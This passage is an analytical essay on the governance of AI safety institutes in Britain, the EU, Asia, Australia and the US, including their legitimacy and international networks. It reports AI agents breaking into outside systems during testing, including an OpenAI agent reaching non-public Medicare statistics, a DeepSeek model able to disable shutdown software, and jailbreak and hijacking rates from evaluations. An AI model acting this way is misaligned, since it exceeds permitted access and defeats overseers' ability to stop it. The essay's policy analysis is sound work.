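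This complaint began soon after the institute was founded. In May 2024 another Commons committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the next government to name any developers that had refused pre-release access, contrary to what they had agreed at Bletchley Park, and to publish the developers' reasons. That month the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that UK AISI's approach was failing to properly assure safety and that UK AISI needed statutory powers. Access has since improved, and by 2026 UK AISI had agreements with the major developers. Critics now worry less about a lack of access than about the possibility that a company could withdraw it.

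Because UK AISI has no statute, it is also unclear what it owes to Parliament. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe what a body does and that a competent forum can make it justify itself and impose consequences. UK AISI publishes many of its results and reported its own July incident, so outsiders can observe a good deal. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) had more difficulty getting it to answer questions. In a letter to the institute's director on 7 September, the committee complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess.

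UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, the month of the request, which may explain part of the delay. A statute could define the institute's obligations to Parliament, for example by requiring an annual report.

### The promised bill

The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised legislation on frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, citing media reports, describes a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Such a bill could have addressed most of the committees' later complaints about the institute.

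The bill did not appear. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation on it was rumoured to have slipped into the following year, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Individual MPs and peers have introduced bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but such bills seldom pass without government support.

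Ministers defended the voluntary system at first. In October 2025 an MP asked what effect mandatory pre-release testing would have. Narayan replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that UK AISI evaluated models in voluntary collaboration with leading developers. In April 2026 Narayan explained in another answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the principle behind the policy was to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use and to help existing regulators become better at it.

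Regulating AI at the point of use is sensible for most systems, because the same model can be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital. It fits frontier models less well. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were still testing the models, so there was no point of use to regulate.

After these incidents the UK government became more open to legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that he said in a speech on 12 October, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He was talking about defending Britain against AI attacks, so this was not a promise of a frontier AI bill. *UK wants to lead the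 world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He quoted a letter from UK AISI, part of which appears in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute had told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far this would go was highly uncertain. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also proposed international guardrails, including prompt reporting of incidents and checks on developers by independent experts.

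However, the system remained voluntary for companies. UK AISI had gained the prime minister's attention and a larger budget, but no right of access. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says that he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill in the announcement concerns the cyber security of essential services.

Britain has some reason to wait before legislating. The business committee notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A developer that disliked a British law could launch its products late in Britain or not at all, and UK AISI might then see less than it does now. The EU has taken this risk, but it has a much larger market to bargain with. But waiting for the technology to settle down seems impractical, since UK AISI's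 letter describes it as speeding up.

### One regulator, thirteen, or a new one beside the institute

The business committee does not want UK AISI to become a regulator. It proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator with legal powers. The regulator could require independent verification of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit releases, and suspend services whose risks their developers cannot control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence.

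This division of labour would protect UK AISI's informal cooperation with companies, because the institute could not fine them. But the regulator would need to use UK AISI's findings, and companies would soon realise that whatever they told the institute might reach the regulator. The bill would have to say which information the two may share with each other. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the non-profit that Cruz attacked, also proposes a regulator for the most advanced AI. Its approach would be "principles-based", meaning that the law would set general aims and leave companies some freedom in how to meet them.

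In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a comprehensive law and a single regulator for AI in every sector. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy, and people's ability to challenge decisions that an AI system helped to make. The committee objects that British law mostly applies when someone puts a system to use, which places responsibility on users instead of designers. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, the new regulator could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw dangerous ones.

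At least 13 existing regulators deal with AI in some way, and in February 2026 three of them told the human rights committee that they would prefer a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, called money the greatest obstacle. Her commission's annual budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a cut of 35 per cent. The data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

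Regulators would naturally rather receive more money themselves than compete with a new regulator, but their objection has some merit in the case of discrimination. The Equality Act already applies if an employer's software unfairly rejects women, and a new AI regulator would have to learn what the commission already knows about employment. Ludlam and her colleagues, who are lawyers, similarly warn that one body might apply the same approach to fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

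However, more money would not solve the problem of unreleased models. The regulators at the hearing said they had no power to approve or refuse new AI products. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. Her comparison is a better argument for checks before release than for a single body covering all AI, because a medicines regulator deals with one kind of product.

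The UK government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The group campaigns for stronger regulation and gave evidence to the inquiry.

### What the new British name left out

UK AISI does little to address the human rights committee's main concerns. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, they wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. Rost and others think this made the institute's task too narrow.

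A government institute has a good reason not to evaluate speech. If UK AISI doesn't rate opinions, nobody can accuse it of censoring them, an accusation American politicians had made against AI safety work. Testing for bias is different because testers can give a recruitment system two applications that are identical except for the name, one a man's and one a woman's, and compare the scores without taking a side in any political debate.

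The government can say that the equality commission and other bodies already deal with discrimination. This is only a partial answer, because the commission's budget is frozen and it has neither UK AISI's staff nor its access to unreleased models.

The renaming also gave earlier critics some of what they wanted. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated and asked for more attention to cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. Both subjects were on the 2025 list.

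The critics are right about UK AISI's mandate, but its research still covers some social questions as well as weapons and hacking. In December 2025 the institute reported that nearly one in ten people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. It also studied political persuasion and found that training models to be more persuasive made them less accurate.

### The steps from a European letter to a fine

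The EU has the legal powers that the British committees want. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These extra duties apply even if the developer puts the model's weights online. Developers have longer to comply for models that were already on sale when the rules took effect.

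The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now proceed in several steps:

1. It requests documents and other information from the developer, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
2. If the information is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
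4. It can fine the developer.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first two steps, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) describes the powers over a model's availability. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent figure therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

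The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date may be when the news became public, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

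One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests in all. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, all of which had not published the required summary or taken part in informal talks. It is therefore unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not named the recipients, although Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

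### Too heavy or too slow

Vice President Vance's complaint that European technology law burdens small firms and punishes American ones also applies to these powers. The fixed €15 million ceiling on fines can hurt a small developer more than a large one, since it equals 15 per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. Officials would presumably set a lower fine for a minor offence, but a young company has to plan for the maximum and pay lawyers to avoid it.

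Foreign companies can also object that they have no vote in Europe. The rules are formally neutral, but the heaviest duties fall mainly on foreign companies because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) confirms that Chinese firms were among those that received requests.

The best answer is that anyone who sells a product in a country has to follow its safety rules. A Japanese carmaker cannot vote in European elections either, but the cars it sells in Europe have to meet European safety rules. The AI Office has stronger input legitimacy in Europe than UK AISI has in Britain because elected governments and a directly elected parliament adopted the AI Act. Companies also had some say in the details, since independent experts consulted them, among others, when writing a voluntary code of practice on how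 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it.

This answer is weaker if a European decision affects people elsewhere. If the Commission made a developer change a model, the company might find it cheaper to change it everywhere than to maintain two versions. Users in Brazil or Canada would then be affected by a decision made by officials they cannot vote out, even if the decision was a good one.

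Critics who want more from the AI Office can point to its slow pace. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for models until two years later. On 11 October, more than a month after sending the requests, the Commission was still reviewing the replies. No fine or compulsory evaluation of a model seems to have become public by early December.

The Commission's technical preparations also lag behind its legal powers. etailment reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. By then, UK AISI had been testing such models for more than two years, though no law required developers to provide them.

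It is harder to establish whether the AI Office has too few people, but its work is certainly growing. It oversees the rules for models, some AI systems built on those models, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. On 2 December it began to share responsibility for a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Officials who handle complaints about such systems have less time for models' biological risks.

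Virkkunen says the EU has enough tools. She notes that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that a panel of 60 scientific experts advises the Commission. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to judge by. An inquiry that could end in a large fine has to give the company time to answer, and an authority that skipped this step would probably lose in court.

### Institutes that work for industry

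Japan, Singapore and South Korea intended their institutes to support domestic industry as well as study risks, so they placed them within or alongside public bodies that promote or develop technology. The institutes seem to have caused much less public controversy than their British and American counterparts.

One can still object that an agency that exists to promote an industry has little reason to publish results that embarrass the industry. An official who helps a company sell its chatbot abroad may be reluctant to report that the chatbot leaks customers' data.

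The institutes' published work shows some independence. The Singaporean and Korean institutes jointly reported that AI agents leak sensitive data in ordinary use. But they criticised a type of product, which is easier than criticising a national company by name. The published results of the Network's exercises also did not show which model earned which score.

South Korea's AI Basic Act includes a provision for the country's institute, which gives it the kind of statutory basis that UK AISI lacks, but it has no more power over companies than UK AISI does. For British reformers, this shows that a statute can protect an institute from being closed by a minister without giving it access to companies' models.

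### The Medicare portal

Australia was late to set up an institute. In August 2025, Greg Sadler of the advocacy group Good Ancestors accused the government of having its "head in the sand" about AI risks, in EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025). The government announced an institute three months later.

Australia's largest dispute over AI safety so far began on 18 June 2026, when an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives this timeline and reports OpenAI's statement that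 the agent had reached no personal health records.

OpenAI's agents had also accessed data on other government sites, at least five in all. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Labor MP Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee on AI, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned to report even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

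The Australian institute would have had little chance of preventing this, because the danger arose inside OpenAI while the company was still evaluating the model. Even a very good test in July would have come too late for Medicare. The British business committee is asking for controls on training, internal use and containment to address the same gap.

Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI supports mandatory disclosure. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company told the hearing that it had notified the New South Wales government of a more recent breach within 48 hours. A reporting law would make companies report that quickly. But companies can only report breaches they have noticed, and OpenAI did not notice a June breach until August. The law would therefore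 work best alongside a duty to monitor agents during training and testing.

Many Australians were already suspicious of AI before the breach became public, so the episode probably did not cause their suspicion. In a JWS Research survey that August, before the news broke, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity, and 28 per cent were conflicted. The survey asked about AI in general, so it does not show whether people who fear AI want the government to test it or doubt that officials understand it well enough to do so.

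### Too much power, too little, or the wrong master

Critics' demands of their national institute depend partly on where AI developers are based. A stronger American institute would mostly restrain American companies, which would benefit their foreign competitors. Britain and Australia mostly import frontier models, so a strict rule would burden their own companies less, and their parliaments have few other ways to influence a developer in California. But Google DeepMind is based in London, so British ministers have more reason to hesitate than Australian ones.

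The complaints that these bodies have too little power and that they answer to the wrong authority call for different remedies. A legal right of access would help UK AISI see more models, but it would not protect a critical report from a prime minister who wants good relations with the company. The institute needs some distance from the government for that, such as the arm's-length status in the reported plans for the British bill. The AI Office has a similar weakness despite its powers, because it is part of the European Commission. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and could be tempted to soften a decision about an American developer in exchange for something else.

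The British business committee's plan deals with part of this problem by giving enforcement to a separate regulator. Elected ministers would still decide how much risk to accept, which is right in a democracy. But they would also still fund and direct the institute that measures the risk, unless the law gave it a protected budget and the right to publish.

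## Whom does the Network leave out, and does that undermine it?

British MPs can question UK AISI's director, and companies can challenge decisions by the EU's AI Office in court. Most people in the world can do neither, although they use many of the same models. The Network's ten members govern roughly one-seventh of the world's population. They do not include China or India, which together have more than a third, or any country in Latin America or the Middle East. Kenya is the only African member.

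A larger membership would make the Network's most sensitive work harder, because secrets leak more easily from a large group. But a small group of like-minded states has no mandate from most of the people its findings affect. Suppose the members found a way to make a popular open-weight model explain how to produce a dangerous virus, and kept it secret. If someone used that method to start an epidemic, it could spread to Brazil and Nigeria, which would have had no say in the decision to keep quiet.

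### What an international body owes to outsiders

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for such cases in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). It was meant for bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council, but also for networks of regulators. Under this standard, a body should have the continuing consent of democratic states. It should also be morally acceptable, useful and true to its declared aims, and open enough for outsiders to judge whether it is all three. Buchanan and Keohane did not require the consent of every state, because that would give each dictatorship a veto over the body. They also did not require a body to be democratic in the way a state is. No international body could meet that requirement, because there is no world public that debates and decides things together.

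Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. The Network doesn't rule anyone, but their standard is still relevant because a legitimate body gives people a reason to go along with its decisions without judging each one on its merits. A government outside the Network needs this kind of reason when a few institutes ask it to believe the result of a secret weapons-related test.

The Network does fairly well on consent. Most of its members are democracies, and they take part freely. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak country really consents to join the WTO, since staying out would harm it so much, but a member of the Network can stop contributing and lose very little. However, ministers and officials set up the Network without a vote in their parliaments, and public consent means less the more steps there are between voters and officials. China's absence matters little under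 this standard, because only the consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights counts. The absence of large democracies such as India and Brazil matters more, though the standard does not require every democracy to take part.

Democratic consent also leaves some people out, because elected governments look after their own citizens first. Buchanan and Keohane point out that democracies tend to be richer and more powerful than other states, so a body that answers only to democracies may neglect the world's poorest people.

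To be morally acceptable, a body must at least not persist in violating basic human rights. The Network easily meets this standard because it only compares tests and publishes advice. Critics might still blame it for not protecting countries without their own institute. Buchanan and Keohane call this kind of argument "duty dumping," meaning that it assumes a body has a duty just because it has the means and nobody else is acting. The Network could train testers in every country, but critics would have to show that it has a duty to do so before calling it illegitimate for not doing it.

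A body must also provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. The Network's joint exercises provide a real but modest benefit by revealing differences in method that an institute testing alone would not notice.

The Network is more vulnerable to the charge that it lacks integrity, meaning that its conduct departs grossly from its declared goals. In 2024 its founders made including countries from all regions one of their four areas of work, but two years later the Network had the same ten members. They have not abandoned the goal, since they have published their guidance for anyone to use and tested models in Telugu and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran is a member. Because the founders worded the promise cautiously, it is hard to break, but it is also of little value to countries outside the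 Network.

Outsiders often cannot see whether a body meets these tests, so Buchanan and Keohane put great weight on information. They compare judging a body to buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car, the buyer is right to suspect a fault. Similarly, a body that keeps refusing to release the facts people need to judge it creates a presumption against itself. The Network has been open about its methods, including its mistakes, but less open about its own workings. For example, the official accounts of its recent meetings do not list who attended.

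Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to challenge a body's goals and the choice of people it answers to. They suggest adapting a procedure from national administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes comments before deciding. The Network's founding statement contains no such procedure. The Network could add one for its guidance with little effort and without revealing secrets.

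Secret tests are harder to reconcile with the standard. Buchanan and Keohane accept that there can be good reasons for secrecy, and preventing the spread of a working method for extracting weapons instructions is surely one. But they warn that the public has no democratic remedy when officials who are not accountable to it act in secret. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could check the work within a member country, but people in other countries have no committee of their own that could do this.

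### China's institutes and its rival organisation

China has researchers who could contribute to the Network's technical work. In February 2025, leading universities, laboratories and government-linked research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Because the association is a coalition, a foreign institute proposing a joint test has to find out which members could run one and whether they can commit the government to anything.

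The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Renmin University and a researcher at the University of Cambridge helped lead the work on the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Contributors came from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Tencent, the British Standards Institution and the French non-profit SaferAI. They assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

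The paper recommends that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable and open to review. The Network's members have been working towards this goal since 2024. The paper does not represent the Chinese government's position, but its recommendations suggest that technical disagreement is not the main obstacle to cooperation.

The Chinese government has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to the World Internet Conference. It began with almost three times as many members as the Network and, unlike the Network, it rests on a formal agreement between states. Its purposes include making AI development beneficial, safe and fair, a far broader task than comparing tests. It is too new for anyone to tell whether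 it will do any technical work. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the number of signatories matters less than how many of them are democracies and whether outsiders can scrutinise the organisation's work.

### Pax Silica and the objection to exclusive groups

Chinese officials also object in principle to groups that leave countries out. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). China made the same objection in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

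The nine partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They promised to work together to combat the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies and to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and computer networks. The State Department's announcement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists five proposed working groups, including one on AI security and resilience.

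If that working group took up model testing, it could compete with the Network. Six of the agreement's ten signatories also belong to the Network, including the United States and Britain, which have the most experience of testing. They might prefer to discuss sensitive findings in a group devoted to security, which would exclude Canada, France and Kenya. The European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Competition with the Network is only a possibility so far, since a supply-chain agreement may never cover model testing.

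China's objection fits Pax Silica better than the Network. The State Department said at the launch of Pax Silica that the initiative was not meant to isolate any country, but its signatories want to keep certain technologies from others. The Network's members publish their guidance, which a laboratory in Shanghai can use as easily as one in London.

The objection has a practical side that also applies to the Network. People around the world download open-weight models from Chinese companies. Unless China cooperates to some degree, the Network's members mostly have to examine these models after release, without the kind of help that OpenAI and Anthropic give the British and American institutes.

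Chinese membership might not bring much of that help, however. British and American security agencies would hardly exchange methods of breaking into computer systems with China. If China joined, the other members would probably stop bringing sensitive findings to the Network and share them elsewhere. They could still compare public tests with Chinese researchers, which would at least show whether both sides measure the same thing.

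### When one rival tests the other

The American institute, then called CAISI, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Critics see them as a weapon in the competition between the two countries, and some of the evidence supports this. CAISI began the work because Trump's AI Action Plan called for it, and its first report, from September 2025, described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

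For that report, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, as CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures. Malicious instructions hijacked agents running on one DeepSeek model 12 times as often as agents running on the American models. When testers used a jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

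These are plausible subjects for a security evaluation, although judging political narratives again raises the problem of officials rating opinions. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also lists cost and adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged. A high price doesn't endanger anyone, and a government institute that reports that a foreign competitor is more expensive and less popular starts to look like a trade promotion agency.

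The dispute became more technical in May 2026, when CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates a candidate's ability from which tasks it solves and which it fails. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored about 800. On the usual scale, a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)). If CAISI's scale works this way, V4 Pro would solve about 7 per cent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

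CAISI based these scores on nine benchmarks, two of them private. Critics quoted by the Russian site Takoe Kino object that nobody else can reproduce the result and that the gap was largest on the private tests. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and V4 Pro about 32. On a public test of scientific reasoning, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent, one point below Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found a widening gap between the two countries, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant one.

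CAISI had good reasons to use private tests. A model may have seen public questions during training, and a test on which two models score 90 and 91 per cent can't distinguish them very well. But outsiders then have to take the tests behind the result on trust, and CAISI belongs to one of the competitors. It could meet this objection by letting a less involved member of the Network, such as Singapore, run the private tests as well.

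The usual defence of CAISI's evaluations is that others can check its methods. This is largely true of V4 Pro, because anyone can download the model and run the seven public benchmarks. DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a fairly similar estimate, putting V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The two sides therefore agree about who is ahead but disagree about the size of the gap.

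CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper than the American model it was compared with on five of seven tests. In June, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as capable in cyber as Opus 4.6, then four months old. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did, but it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these results if it only wanted to discredit Chinese products.

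In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They released the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an exception to the halt in the American institute's publications since June. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The other was The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports these results:

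| Measure | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave the model full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with either test. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions still have them. The table therefore compares the models' ability fairly, but it is a poor guide to what a criminal could do today, because the weaker model may be easier to misuse.

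The British institute's participation makes the result more credible, though Britain is a close American ally. The institutes did not name the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, whereas CAISI's report on V4 Pro described a growing gap. The two institutes' comparisons differed somewhat, but a politician could easily pick whichever trend suited the argument.

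Chinese evaluators have started to provide another check. In October a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In November the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had commissioned. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the result. DeepSeek still chose and paid its evaluator, but the US government has published less than this about its own agreements with developers.

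Rivalry has clearly influenced which models CAISI evaluates and how it describes them. There is much less evidence that rivalry has led CAISI to falsify its measurements, and the overlap with DeepSeek's own estimate is evidence that it has not. The damage to the Network is mainly a loss of trust, because a Chinese researcher who reads the phrase "adversary AI" has reason to doubt that the institute using it wants a neutral science of measurement.

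### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks directly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The next meeting is to take place by November. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

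Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might retaliate. A quick warning, with technical evidence, could stop them. This scenario is plausible because in the summer of 2026, agents from two American companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

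By mid-November, however, the notification mechanism was not yet working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed it in September, but the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reports, citing Reuters. Bessent said they would use talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

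Shared testing methods would make the warnings more useful. One government can learn little from a success rate the other reports unless it knows how many attempts the model had. The Network's members have spent two years on such questions, and their published guidance could save the two governments some work.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV reported on the talks. The next day Bessent described an agreement on the military use of AI that included human involvement and other safeguards. Its scope is unclear from his wording in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, because he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" but of a ban on autonomy only for "major"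 military actions. If the ban covers only major actions, a drone might still be allowed to choose a target by itself in a border skirmish.

The two governments are still competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the race for AI supremacy, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

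Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the channel has little claim to legitimacy. One of its two parties is not a democracy, much about its terms remains unclear, and other countries have no way to contest them. But Buchanan and Keohane allow that a body with serious defects may still deserve support if the alternative is bad enough and the body can correct itself. A channel that prevents two nuclear powers from mistaking an accident for an attack would be a good candidate for such support.

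### Kenya and India

The Washington–Beijing channel includes the most powerful country outside the Network but gives no other country a say. Less powerful countries can also contribute, as Kenya has shown. It joined the Network without a working institute but took part in both of the later joint exercises, and the multilingual one exposed a weakness in Kiswahili that an English test would have missed.

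But Kenya has only about 4 per cent of Africa's people, and no other African country chose it as a representative. That exercise covered ten languages but not Hausa or Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak. A government in Nigeria or Ethiopia that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe in its own languages has to find out for itself.

India's absence is harder to explain. It had no institute when the Network began, but neither did Kenya. India announced an institute two months later and hosted the global AI summit in February 2026. It also signed the Pax Silica declaration in November, so it does not seem to object to small American-led groups. Admitting India would do more for the Network's democratic consent than admitting any other country, because it would give the world's most populous democracy a say in the common methods. India would also bring native speakers of Telugu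 and many other languages that the members now have to test as outsiders.

### What the United Nations can and cannot do

The two UN bodies on AI have broader consent than the Network does. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by a resolution it adopted without a vote.

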